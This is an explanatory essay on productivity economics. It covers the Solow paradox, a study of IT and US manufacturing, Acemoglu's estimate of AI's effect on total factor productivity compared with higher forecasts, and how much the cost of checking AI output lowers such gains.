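Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, who had explained the surge in productivity growth, didn't foresee the slowdown that followed. They found that IT had become less important to growth after the dot-com crash of 2000, when the share prices of internet companies collapsed, but they still projected productivity growth of around 2.4% a year for the next decade. Actual growth was roughly half that.

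If computers mainly allowed firms to make one-off improvements, they would produce only a short surge in productivity growth. A company that reorganises its warehouse around a computer system gets more output per hour from then on, but its growth returns to the earlier rate once the reorganisation is complete. Solow's paradox was therefore only partly resolved, because computers eventually raised measured productivity but restored the growth rate of the years before 1973 for no more than about a decade.

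## What did Acemoglu and his colleagues find in US manufacturing?

Stiroh's comparison of 61 industries ended in 1999, while productivity was still growing quickly. In *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues followed American manufacturers for another ten years. Industries that spent heavily on computers had pulled ahead of the others in output per worker, but almost all of the lead came from industries that made computers. Among the other industries, heavy computer users gained a few percentage points in the late 1990s but had lost them by 2009.

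The paper is about computers and computer-controlled machines. It doesn't mention the cost of checking, and its data don't show how workers spent their time. It matters to the debate about AI because it questions how much computers helped the firms that bought them.

### The view they tested

Acemoglu and his colleagues challenge what they call the "technological-discontinuity" view, which Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee had argued for in *Race Against the Machine* (2011). On this view, IT was raising productivity fast, above all in the industries that used it most, so the Solow paradox was long over. The view also held that IT was making workers redundant and that future workplaces would need far fewer of them.

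Two trends seemed to support this. Workers' share of national income had been falling in many countries for about three decades, and the pay of the typical American worker had grown much more slowly than productivity.

If IT cuts the cost of making things, the industries that use it most should be able to lower their prices and sell more. Acemoglu and his colleagues therefore treat rising output as the minimum to expect. Employment is harder to predict, because a firm that automates needs fewer workers per product but may sell more of them.

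### Data and method

The data come from annual government surveys of factories and cover 387 manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009. For each industry, Acemoglu and his colleagues calculated the share of investment spending that went to computers in each of six years between 1977 and 2007, then averaged the six shares. The average industry spent 5.65% of its investment on computers, with a range from under 0.5% to nearly 23%. The standard deviation, which measures how widely industries differ, was 3.8 points, so an industry one standard deviation above the average spent about 9.5%.

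Each industry keeps the same IT score for the whole period. The regression is

100 × log(Y<sub>jt</sub>) = γ<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>t</sub> + β<sub>t</sub> × IT<sub>j</sub> + e<sub>jt</sub>

Y<sub>jt</sub> is an outcome, such as output per worker, for industry j in year t. γ<sub>j</sub> captures permanent differences between industries, such as oil refineries producing more per worker than bakeries. δ<sub>t</sub> captures anything that affects all industries equally in a given year, such as a recession. IT<sub>j</sub> is the industry's IT score in standard deviations, and e<sub>jt</sub> is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

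The main result is β<sub>t</sub>, which measures how much more the outcome grew between 1980 and year t in an industry one standard deviation above the average than in an average one. It is zero in 1980 by construction and is expressed in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes. For example, growth of 10 log points is growth of 10.5%.

Acemoglu and colleagues mainly measure output by real shipments, the value of the goods that factories send out, adjusted for price changes. They describe the exercise as simple and descriptive. Industries that buy many computers may differ from others in many ways, so β<sub>t</sub> doesn't isolate the effect of computers.

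### Computer makers and computer users

Across all 387 industries, output per worker grew about 10 log points more per decade for each additional standard deviation of IT. That is a large gain over thirty years, and it seems to confirm that computers had raised productivity.

Acemoglu and colleagues then removed 28 industries that make computers, chips and other electronics, which left 359. Without them, the advantage of heavy IT users was smaller, peaking at a few percentage points in the late 1990s. It faded after 2001, and by 2009 heavy users had gained nothing relative to other industries over the whole period.

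The few industries that make computers can drive the overall result because they also bought many computers and their measured productivity grew enormously. Suppose output per worker grows by 20% in nine industries, however many computers they buy, and triples in a tenth, which makes computers and buys the most. A line drawn through all ten will show productivity rising with computer purchases, although the purchases made no difference in nine of them.

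Houseman (2018), in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, explains why the growth of computer makers looks so high. If buyers will pay 15% more for this year's faster computer, statisticians count 100 of the new machines as 115 of the old. Measured this way, real output in the US computer and electronics industry grew by 19,257% between 1977 and 2016, while output in the rest of manufacturing grew by 45%. Houseman thinks the adjustment is correct because the machines did improve. But the growth reflects better products more than faster production, and it doesn't mean American factories made more computers. Much of the production moved to Asia.

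These industries also account for much of the later slowdown. Makers of chips and computers together added 1.26 percentage points a year to TFP growth in manufacturing from 1992 to 2004, and 0.16 points a year from 2004 to 2016, according to the BLS's *Contributions to manufacturing sector multifactor productivity growth* (multifactor productivity is another name for TFP).

An earlier comparison, in *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* (Issues in Science and Technology), found that labour productivity grew 5.7% a year from 1990 to 1996 in manufacturing industries that had invested heavily in computers, and 2.6% in the others. If the first group included computer makers, their productivity growth could explain much of the difference.

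Poor measurement may account for some of the evidence for a small gain. Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, also trace nearly all measured TFP growth in manufacturing since 1987 to a few computer-related industries. But they argue that the official price indexes miss many improvements in quality, and that TFP growth in durable goods is 1.7 percentage points higher than in the official statistics. If the missing growth is mostly in computers and electronics, it doesn't affect the result for the other 359 industries. If it is spread more widely, some of those industries may have gained more than Acemoglu and colleagues could measure.

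### Output fell, and employment fell faster

Output per worker can rise because output grows or because the number of workers shrinks. In logs, the relationship is exact:

growth in output per worker = growth in output − growth in workers

Suppose an industry has 1,000 workers and ships $200 million of goods a year, or $200,000 per worker. Some years later it has 800 workers and ships $180 million. Output has fallen by 10%, but output per worker has risen by 12.5%, to $225,000. An industry that kept all 1,000 workers and raised its shipments to $225 million would have the same productivity gain, even though its output grew.

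Acemoglu and colleagues found that in the 1980s, output in the manufacturing industries with the most IT grew at best slightly faster than in other industries. It fell behind in the 1990s, when computers were expected to bring benefits, and fell behind faster in the 2000s. Employment in these industries dropped even more sharply from the early 1990s to the early 2000s, which is why their output per worker rose.

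In a preliminary draft, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2013) estimated that output fell by 20 to 30 log points, or roughly 18% to 26%, between 1991 and 2004 for each standard deviation of IT intensity. For this estimate, they measured an industry's IT intensity only by its computer spending from 1977 to 1987.

These falls are all relative to other industries. Real output in the average industry outside computer-making grew by 25 log points between 1990 and 2000, so an industry could fall ten points behind and still grow.

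After about 2000, employment in IT-intensive industries stopped falling relative to other industries, but their relative output kept falling, so they lost their lead in output per worker. This timing also counts against the claim that IT caused America's weak job growth in the 2000s, since the relative job losses in these industries had already happened.

Acemoglu and colleagues found that real shipments and the dollar value of sales both fell. They considered two benign explanations, but neither accounts for both declines. If customers bought only slightly more when prices dropped, an industry that cut its prices would earn less, but it would still ship at least as many goods. If the price indexes missed improvements in quality, real shipments would look too low, but this wouldn't affect the dollar value of sales, which needs no price index.

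However, the two explanations could work together. Suppose toolmakers use computers to design a drill that lasts twice as long and costs the same. Their customers need fewer drills, so sales in dollars fall. If the price index treats the new drill as equal to the old one, real shipments also fall, even though the industry now does more for its customers with less labour. Acemoglu and colleagues found that prices in IT-intensive industries had not fallen relative to those in other industries. This surprised them, and they accept that undetected quality improvements might have offset lower costs.

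### Other measures of IT

Computers' share of investment spending is a crude measure of how much an industry depends on them, and a thirty-year average might be out of date for the 2000s. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with computer spending from three shorter periods. The oldest figures, from 1977 and 1982, best predicted productivity growth in the 1990s, and the newest, from 2002 and 2007, were the worst predictor. None predicted faster growth in the 2000s.

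Computer spending also does not include computers built into other equipment. In 1988 and 1993, the US Census Bureau asked factories which of seventeen advanced technologies they used, including computer-aided design, numerically controlled machines, robots and lasers for working materials. It surveyed only five broad sectors, including machinery, transport equipment and metal products. Excluding computer makers, these sectors contain 120 industries, whose factories used 36% of the technologies on average.

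This measure gives a better result for IT. Output per worker grew relatively fast through the 1980s and 1990s in industries that used more of the technologies. The pattern was much clearer than in industries that spent more on computers. But the gain stopped growing after 1999, and output again fell behind.

| Outcome, compared with industries that used less IT | Computer spending, 359 industries | Seventeen technologies, 120 industries |
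|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | Up by a few points in the late 1990s, no gain left by 2009 | Faster growth in the 1980s and 1990s, little after 1999 |
| Output | Behind from the 1990s, more so in the 2000s | Behind sharply from 1992 to 1996, with no recovery |
| Employment | Down sharply from the early 1990s to the early 2000s, then steady | Much the same |
| TFP, 1990–2009 | Slower growth | No relation |

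The two measures are almost unrelated. Among the 120 industries, those that spent a larger share of investment on computers were, if anything, slightly less likely to use the seventeen technologies. At least one of the measures must therefore be a poor guide to IT use in general. The choice of measure affects the results for output per worker much more than those for output and employment.

Acemoglu and colleagues put less weight on the TFP results, because calculating TFP requires price indexes for materials and equipment, and those indexes may be wrong. They also found that the industries whose computer spending grew fastest had no faster growth in output or output per worker than the rest. Those industries did spend somewhat more on the wages of office, technical and managerial staff, which fits older evidence that computers raise the demand for skilled workers.

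Acemoglu and his colleagues conclude that declarations of the Solow paradox's death "may have been premature". In the 2013 draft, they call the results a puzzle for others to work on, not a definitive refutation.

### Competition from China

Houseman thinks the pattern looks like the effect of foreign trade. Imports tend to hurt the factories that need the most labour for each dollar of output. When those factories close, average output per worker rises even if nobody works any differently.

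The shrinking industry in the example could have changed in this way. Suppose its 1,000 workers include 200 at an old factory that ships $20 million a year, or $100,000 per worker. Cheap imports force the factory to close. The other 800 workers still ship $180 million a year, so the industry's output per worker rises from $200,000 to $225,000 without any new technology.

Houseman cites a study of makers of wooden bedroom and dining-room furniture, whose employment halved between 1997 and 2007 as Asian imports surged. Two very large factories survived. One made furniture that customers put together at home, which saved the labour of assembly. The other imported all of its wooden furniture from China.

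Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues also studied competition from Chinese imports in *Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2015). They report that China's share of US manufacturing imports rose from 4.5% in 1991 to 23.1% in 2011. They estimate that an increase in Chinese imports worth 1% of an industry's US market cut the industry's employment by about 1.3%. When they allowed for differences in computer spending, high-tech equipment, wages and other features of production, the estimate fell only to 1.1%. Outside computer-making, industries exposed to Chinese imports also had lower sales in dollars and lower real shipments, the same combination that they had found hard to explain in their 2014 paper.

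This makes trade a plausible but unproven explanation. It could explain the 2014 results only if the most IT-intensive industries also faced more foreign competition than others, which the 2014 paper doesn't test. The timing fits only in part. Chinese imports grew about three times as fast from 1999 to 2007 as from 1991 to 1999, which matches the faster relative fall in IT-intensive industries' output. But employment in those industries had stopped falling behind by then.

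### Gains outside the comparison

The method can't detect a gain that all industries share, because the year term δ<sub>t</sub> absorbs it. Output per worker in the average industry outside computer-making nearly doubled between 1980 and 2009, rising by 67 log points. If computers had produced half of that growth, equally in every industry, β<sub>t</sub> would still have been zero. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that IT may have spread so widely that even industries with little of it were changing fast.

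A comparison of industries can also miss gains that pass from one to another. A supplier that becomes more efficient may lower its prices, and its customers may then expand. According to the review *Technology and jobs* (2022), Autor and Salomons found that higher TFP in supplier industries went with more employment and hours worked in their customer industries.

Acemoglu and his colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only manufacturing. They doubted that this explained the results, because Stiroh had found IT-related gains in manufacturing in the 1990s, and because productivity had long grown faster in manufacturing than in the rest of the economy. The second reason is weak, because Houseman shows that without the computer industry, manufacturing productivity has grown no faster than the private-sector average, or only a little faster.

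Computer investment was also highly concentrated in services rather than manufacturing, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*, and service output is hard to measure. In *Do Computers Make Output Harder to Measure?* (2000), McGuckin and Stiroh note that productivity growth had remained sluggish in the most computer-intensive service industries while it sped up in manufacturing. They suggest that IT may be part of the problem, because it produces output that statisticians find increasingly hard to measure. If so, a version of the 2014 study for services might also find no gain, even if there was one.

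Later work by three of the same economists supports the idea that the effects of IT had moved out of manufacturing. Houseman reports that Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2015) compared local labour markets across the United States from 1980 to 2007. The effects of automation in manufacturing were strongest in the 1980s and had largely faded by the 2000s, while its effects outside manufacturing were growing. Areas with many routine jobs, which are the easiest to automate, had no net loss of employment, but their mix of occupations changed. This fits the 2014 finding that IT-intensive factories had no further productivity gains after the 1990s, and leaves open the possibility that offices and shops did have further gains.

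## How large a gain does Acemoglu expect from AI, and where does checking enter?

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) in the American economy by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.06 percentage points a year. A gain that small would be hard to see in the statistics.

Acemoglu reached this figure by multiplying four numbers. Other economists have used different numbers in the same formula and got results ten or even thirty times as large. The cost of checking isn't one of the four numbers, although one of them includes part of it.

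### Hulten's theorem

The formula is

gain in TFP ≈ share of GDP that AI affects × average cost saving

Suppose that writing standard letters accounts for 2% of GDP and a new tool makes it 10% cheaper. The economy can then produce everything it did before with about 0.2% less labour and capital, so TFP rises by about 0.2%. Firms will also write more letters and move some staff to other work, but Hulten's theorem shows that these adjustments add almost nothing when the improvement is small. In a competitive economy, the last hour spent on letters is worth about as much as the last hour spent on anything else, so moving an hour between them changes little.

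The theorem gives a one-off rise in the level of productivity. It is less accurate for very large savings.

Acemoglu took most of the inputs from other people's research.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI | 20% | GPT-4's ratings of 19,265 job tasks, weighted by wages |
| Share of that work worth doing with AI within ten years | 23% | A study of software that recognises images |
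| Labour cost saved | 27% | The average of a writing experiment (40%) and a customer-support study (14%) |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | National accounts for the industries concerned |

The first two give the share of GDP that AI affects, 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6%. The other two give the average cost saving, 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%. Labour's share comes in because the experiments measured only workers' time, and firms also pay for equipment and buildings. The result is

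0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

Other papers often quote 0.07 points a year. This figure comes from an April 2024 draft that put the gain at 0.71%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The draft used a labour share of 0.57, which accounts for the whole difference.

The 23% is the weakest input, because Acemoglu had no similar estimate for language models and applied the figure for image recognition to all AI. When he included the Copilot trial, in which programmers took 56% less time, the average saving rose to 36% and the TFP gain to 0.89%. Raising the 23% to 30% gave a TFP gain of about 0.9%.

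Acemoglu expects GDP to grow somewhat more than TFP, because firms would invest more. He puts the rise in GDP at 0.93% to 1.16% over ten years, or up to 1.56% if there is an investment boom. But he treats TFP as the better guide to how much people gain, because the extra investment comes out of consumption.

Acemoglu left new products and new kinds of work out of his estimate, though he thinks they could bring larger gains. He also left out AI's effect on science, because he did not expect large advances from it within ten years. AI has since done a good deal in mathematics, but new theorems add little to GDP directly.

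### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu thinks 0.66% is probably too high, because the experiments behind the 27% used tasks that suit AI. He calls a task easy to learn if it has a reliable measure of success and a simple link between actions and success. Boiling an egg is easy to learn, and so is writing well-known code, which either runs or crashes.

A persistent cough is hard for an AI model to learn to diagnose because it has many possible causes and there is no large collection of confirmed diagnoses and cures to learn from. The model can learn from what doctors do, but without a measure of success, nobody can pick out the best doctors for it to copy. Acemoglu therefore expects AI to perform such tasks about as well as the average person who does them, which makes the possible gain smaller.

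To divide the 4,089 exposed tasks, he used the wording of their official descriptions and a program trained on 500 tasks that had already been sorted by hand. The program rated maintaining equipment service records as almost certainly easy and interviewing credit card applicants as probably hard. By wages, about 73% of the exposed work was easy. Nobody had measured the savings on hard tasks, so Acemoglu assumed 7% of labour costs, half the saving in customer support. After the adjustment for labour's share, this becomes 3.7%, and the estimate falls to

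(0.033 × 0.144) + (0.013 × 0.037) = 0.0053, or 0.53%

The 7% is a guess, but it has little effect on the result. If AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the gain would still be 0.48%.

### Learning a task and checking it

If nobody can measure whether a task has succeeded, people will struggle to check an AI model's attempt at it. Acemoglu's hard tasks, which include evaluating scholarly work and the accuracy of data, therefore overlap with the tasks that are expensive to verify in Catalini, Hui and Wu's model. But his distinction between easy and hard tasks is about how AI learns, and he doesn't count the hours people spend checking what it produces.

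A task can be easy for AI to learn but slow for people to check. Acemoglu generally treats drafting and writing as easy because models have vast amounts of text to learn from, but a lawyer still has to look up every citation in a draft. He accepts that treating writing as easy may understate how hard some of it is.

Formal proof is the opposite case, because no simple rule leads to a proof but a computer can check one. Acemoglu notes a similar case in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. The problem is extremely complicated, but scientists can observe the right answers, so a model with enough computing power could outperform people. AI's rapid progress in mathematics since then suggests that a reliable measure of success matters more than a simple way to achieve it.

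The 27% saving already accounts for the user's own checking. In the writing experiment, people could use ChatGPT's draft with what Acemoglu calls "some verification and modification", and the time this took was counted, as was the time spent reading suggestions in customer support. The 27% leaves out later checking by a reviewer or client, and the harm from errors that nobody catches. Acemoglu also ignores changes in quality. Quality rose in the writing experiment and may have fallen slightly in customer support.

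Economists could instead model the supervision of AI as paid work, as *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) does. In its model, firms need one kind of labour to manage AI's work and another to do the remaining tasks by hand, each with its own wage. Each firm must use the two in fixed proportions, but the economy as a whole can shift between them because some firms use AI better than others.

### So-so automation

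Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo developed the term "so-so automation" for automation that replaces workers but raises productivity little. In Acemoglu's model, automation takes tasks away from workers, which lowers the demand for their labour. It also cuts costs, which makes the economy richer and raises the demand for labour elsewhere. If the saving is small, this rise in demand is too small to make up for the fall.

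The cost of checking can turn a good investment into so-so automation. Suppose a firm pays ten clerks $500,000 a year in total and replaces them with a tool that costs $50,000. If one expert on $100,000 can check all the tool's work, the firm's costs fall by 70%. If the work needs four such experts, costs fall by only 10%, but just as many clerks lose their jobs.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, argue that a tool has to be nearly flawless to replace a person, because nobody would accept a spreadsheet that made up its figures. A tool that helps an expert, such as a doctor's stethoscope, can be useful even if it is much less reliable. They describe incremental automation as "somewhat overrated" and want developers to build more tools that extend what workers can do.

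One of their examples is Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers. It drafts maintenance reports, which engineers then correct, and it has reportedly halved the time a report takes. Another is a search tool at the US patent office that suggests documents similar to those an examiner has already found. A poor suggestion takes the examiner only a moment to dismiss.

This doesn't remove the cost of checking, because the expert has to notice when the tool is wrong. Comparing AI to a stethoscope is generous, since a stethoscope doesn't make up what the doctor hears. In the experiment with Boston Consulting Group, GPT-4 assisted the consultants rather than replacing them, but on one task they made more mistakes with it than without it.

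Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also explain why a firm might choose automation that lowers productivity. Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour but could earn only $25 elsewhere, and a machine can do the same job for $35 an hour. The firm saves $5 an hour by replacing the worker. But the economy loses $10 an hour, because it spends $35 on the machine to free up labour worth only $25 elsewhere. The firm still gains because the worker bears a loss of $15 an hour.

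They set out nine policy directions, including public support for such tools in health care and education and a tax code that no longer favours automation. Gans objects in *WTF is pro worker AI* that the paper never makes clear what "pro-worker AI" means. Acemoglu had already written in 2024 that AI could bring much larger gains if the industry concentrated on giving teachers, nurses and electricians reliable information. More reliable information would also need less checking.

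### Why other forecasts are higher

Haskel and Corrado report that forecasts of AI's effect on US labour productivity growth range from 0.12 percentage points a year, by Acemoglu, to 3.5 in a study by the consultancy McKinsey. Several of these forecasts use Acemoglu's formula, so we can see where they differ.

| Estimate | Work exposed | Share worth doing with AI | Labour cost saved | Labour's share | TFP gain over ten years |
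|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.535 | 0.66% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.57 | 6.8% |
| Merali | 19.9% | 100% | 175% | 0.57 | 19.9% |

The gain estimated in Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024) is about ten times Acemoglu's. The biggest difference is exposure to AI, which they put at 60%, three times Acemoglu's 20%. The 60% comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, while the 20% comes from ratings of individual tasks. Their share of exposed tasks worth doing with AI is also 2.2 times as large. They point out that Acemoglu's 23% reflects computing costs at the time of the study, and they assume these costs will fall by 22% a year. Acemoglu had already argued that firms also pay for programming and data, which don't get cheaper when computer chips do. Aghion and Bunel's saving per task is 1.5 times Acemoglu's because they include the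 Copilot trial.

Using different published values for each input, Aghion and Bunel estimate gains of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. Their comparison of AI with electricity and computers gives 0.8 to 1.3 points. None of these figures includes AI's help in finding new ideas, which they think could raise growth permanently. But they add that after AI has suggested several million new materials, somebody still has to test them in a laboratory.

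Merali forecasts a gain of about 20%, based on the experiment with consultants, analysts and managers. People with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute, and Merali assumes that models will keep cutting task times by 8% a year. By the middle of the decade, workers would be 175% more productive than people without AI (1.813 ÷ 0.92<sup>5</sup> = 2.75 times as productive). Merali drops the 23% because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages.

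The formula takes a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%, so 175% is too large. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast saves 64% of the time. With 64%, the formula gives 7.2%, and with Acemoglu's 23% restored it gives 1.7%. The 20% figure depends on people using all the time they save to do 2.75 times as much of the same work, and on the extra work being worth as much as the original.

For *Estimating productivity gains*, Anthropic sampled 100,000 conversations with its Claude models and had Claude estimate how long each task would take with and without AI. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and Claude cut that time by about 80%. Anthropic calculates that today's models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade. According to TIME, the equivalent for TFP is 1.1 points a year, which is about 17 times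 Acemoglu's figure.

The 80% saving explains a factor of three of the gap. For Acemoglu's formula to give an 11% gain over ten years with that saving, AI would also have to affect about 26% of GDP instead of 4.6%. *AI Economics* (2026) attributes the gap to a disagreement about what AI does when people use it.

Transcripts don't show how long users spend checking an answer after they close the conversation, so Anthropic's estimates probably leave out much of that time. Anthropic later allowed for tasks that Claude doesn't complete reliably, which reduced its estimate from 1.8 points to about 1.0, according to *ChatGPT, Claude, and Productivity*, a blog post by the vendor Gend. This adjustment still doesn't include the time people need to find out which answers failed.

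Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) at the OECD adapt Acemoglu's method to individual industries and vary a different input, the speed at which firms adopt AI. They project that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain, according to SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*. The range is lower for Italy and Japan, at 0.2 to 0.8 points, because they adopt AI more slowly and have fewer of the industries it affects most.

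### Which inputs are out of date

Progress since 2024 has probably made the 20% estimate for exposed work too low. That figure came from GPT-4's ratings, which allowed for software that people might later build around such models, but Acemoglu counted only tasks in which AI could handle more than half of the activities. On OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professionals nearly seven times as often as GPT-4o. Agents can now complete long tasks that a chat assistant could only help with. But much work is still physical, and GDPval doesn't cover it.

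The 23% also looks too low. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, computing costs will rule out few office tasks. Acemoglu was also cautious because under 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019. About a quarter now use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Using AI takes much less commitment than investing in it, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

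The evidence against the 27% saving is weaker. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, in which AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, equivalent to about 21% less time per task. Developers who returned for METR's second trial took 18% less time, although METR thinks that understates the gain. In Merali's experiment, the rise in earnings implies a saving of about 45%. All of these trials used older tools than today's, so the saving may now be higher, but nobody has measured it well.

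### An illustration with newer inputs

The calculation below shows how much the result could change. It isn't a forecast. It assumes that 40% of work is exposed to AI, midway between Acemoglu's figure and Aghion and Bunel's. Firms use AI for half of that work within ten years, and it saves 45% of the time, as in Merali's experiment. Labour's share stays at 0.535. The gain in TFP is then

0.40 × 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.535 = 0.048, or 4.8%

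This is about half a percentage point a year, seven times Acemoglu's estimate. The 45% saving already accounts for the user's own checking, so any further deduction must be for checking by other people. Graders in OpenAI's GDPval study took 27% as long to review the work as professionals had taken to do it. If someone spent that long checking every piece of AI-assisted work, on top of any review it would have had anyway, the saving would fall from 45% to 18%.

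| Inputs | Time saved | TFP gain over ten years | Time saved after extra checking | TFP gain after extra checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 27% | 0.66% | 0% | None |
| Newer | 45% | 4.8% | 18% | 1.9% |

With the newer inputs, the extra checking removes three-fifths of the gain, leaving about three times Acemoglu's estimate. With his own inputs, it removes the whole gain.

A deduction of 27% is probably too high for most work. Many firms already review what their staff write without AI, and few would check every routine document this thoroughly. With the newer inputs, each tenth of the original working time spent on extra checking lowers the ten-year gain by about 1.1 points. If quicker methods, such as AI reviewers, kept extra checking to a tenth of that time, the gain would be 3.7%.

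## Do US productivity statistics show gains from AI?

With newer inputs, Acemoglu's formula gives a gain in total factor productivity (TFP) of about half a percentage point a year. US output per hour has recently grown about a percentage point a year faster than it did between 2005 and 2022, so a half-point gain from AI could be part of the speed-up. But more than half of the speed-up seems to come from heavier investment and more intensive use of people and machines. The figures also vary too much to show whether AI has added a few tenths of a point.

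### Output per hour since 2021

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, according to the BLS release of 8 December. An annual rate shows how much output per hour would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so the rise over the three months was about 1.2%. The table shows growth over whole years, which is steadier.

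| Period | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.1% |
| 2022 | −1.5% |
| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.1% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

US productivity has grown by an average of 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5% of 2007–2019 but only slightly above the long-run average. Growth was slower in 2025 than in 2024, although many more people used AI at work. One year's change proves little, but a productivity boom does not appear to have started.

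These figures change a good deal after publication. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, points out that statisticians calculate output per hour from three sets of data (spending and incomes, prices, and hours), all of which contain errors. In early March 2026, BLS put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, then cut the figure to 1.8% later that month (Used Car News, *Productivity Increased in Q4*). The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), was later raised by 1.3 points, which lifted growth over the whole year from 2.1% to 2.4%. The annual figures in the table for 2021 to 2025 date from March 2026, and a full revision of the national accounts in September may have changed them slightly.

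### Frey's 0.2%

Frey's article in Social Europe contrasts the 1.8% for late 2025 with what it describes as a cleaner measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which removes the effect of running people and machines harder. According to Frey, that measure shows labour productivity growing by 0.2% over the year.

The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) makes that adjustment to TFP, not to labour productivity. Its August 2026 update gives annualised growth for the last quarter of 2025 of 0.30% in adjusted TFP and 2.33% in labour productivity. Frey's 0.2% is therefore almost certainly an earlier estimate of adjusted TFP growth, and it may cover one quarter rather than a year.

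The adjustment is for utilisation, meaning how hard people work and how many hours machines run. Suppose six restaurant staff serve 60 meals on a quiet evening and 90 on a busy one. Output per hour is 50% higher on the busy evening, but the restaurant has no better technology. The Fed's economists estimate how much utilisation has changed and subtract it:

adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − growth in utilisation

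| Quarter | Labour productivity | TFP | Utilisation | Adjusted TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, third | 4.55% | 3.52% | 1.16% | 2.35% |
| 2025, fourth | 2.33% | 1.02% | 0.72% | 0.30% |
| 2026, first | 0.08% | 0.18% | 2.32% | −2.13% |
| 2026, second | 1.20% | −0.34% | 1.85% | −2.19% |
| Average | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.5% | −0.4% |

Mixing up the two measures affects Frey's argument. In the last quarter of 2025, adjusted TFP grew about 2 percentage points more slowly than labour productivity, and utilisation explains only 0.7 points of that gap. The other 1.3 points come from workers having more equipment and skill, which Frey's description leaves out. If AI helps workers partly by giving them more software and computing power, some of its effect will be in those 1.3 points.

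Adjusted TFP is still the better guide to whether technology has improved, and it does not support the idea of an AI boom. Taken literally, the average of −0.4% means that American businesses became slightly worse at turning inputs into output while AI was spreading, which is hard to believe. Nobody can observe utilisation directly, and the adjusted figure swung from 2.35% to −2.13% in six months, so a single year of data is weak evidence in either direction.

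### Where the faster growth came from

Longer periods are more reliable. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, compares the recent pickup in the business sector with earlier periods.

| Period | Output per hour | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% a year | 2.0% a year |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% a year | 0.5% a year |
| Early 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% a year | 0.7% a year |

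Since 2023, investment and higher utilisation have together contributed 1.3 points of the 2.5% growth in output per hour, nearly double their earlier contribution. TFP has contributed 0.7 points, and changes in workers' skills and experience account for the remaining half point. TFP's share of the growth is less than a third, compared with about three-fifths during the computer boom.

Li also checks whether productivity has improved more in the industries that use AI most, much as Stiroh did for computers. According to Census Bureau surveys, AI use is highest in professional services, information, finance and education. Professional services' contribution to national productivity growth rose more from 2006–2019 to 2024–2025 than any other industry's. Information, finance and education didn't contribute more than before. The comparison is rough because it covers only two recent years and the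 output of banks and schools is hard to measure.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), by Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster, uses a statistical model in which the economy alternates between long periods of fast and slow growth. The model gives a 57% chance that the economy is in a fast period based on labour productivity up to the end of 2025, but a 21% chance based on adjusted total factor productivity.

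The researchers then ran the model on data ending in 1997, when the computer boom had already begun. Both probabilities were rising, but neither was conclusive, and the labour productivity result was again the more hopeful. The researchers take this as a reason for cautious optimism. The 1997 result shows that a mixed signal doesn't rule out a boom, but an economy with no boom coming could produce the same signal.

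### Has a liftoff begun?

Brynjolfsson thinks US productivity statistics have begun to show gains from AI. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that he argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that the United States was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", the rising part of the productivity J-curve. Official statisticians had just cut their estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters expected GDP to have grown at an annual rate of 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025. If output had grown that fast with so few added workers, productivity must have jumped. Brynjolfsson estimated that it rose 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade.

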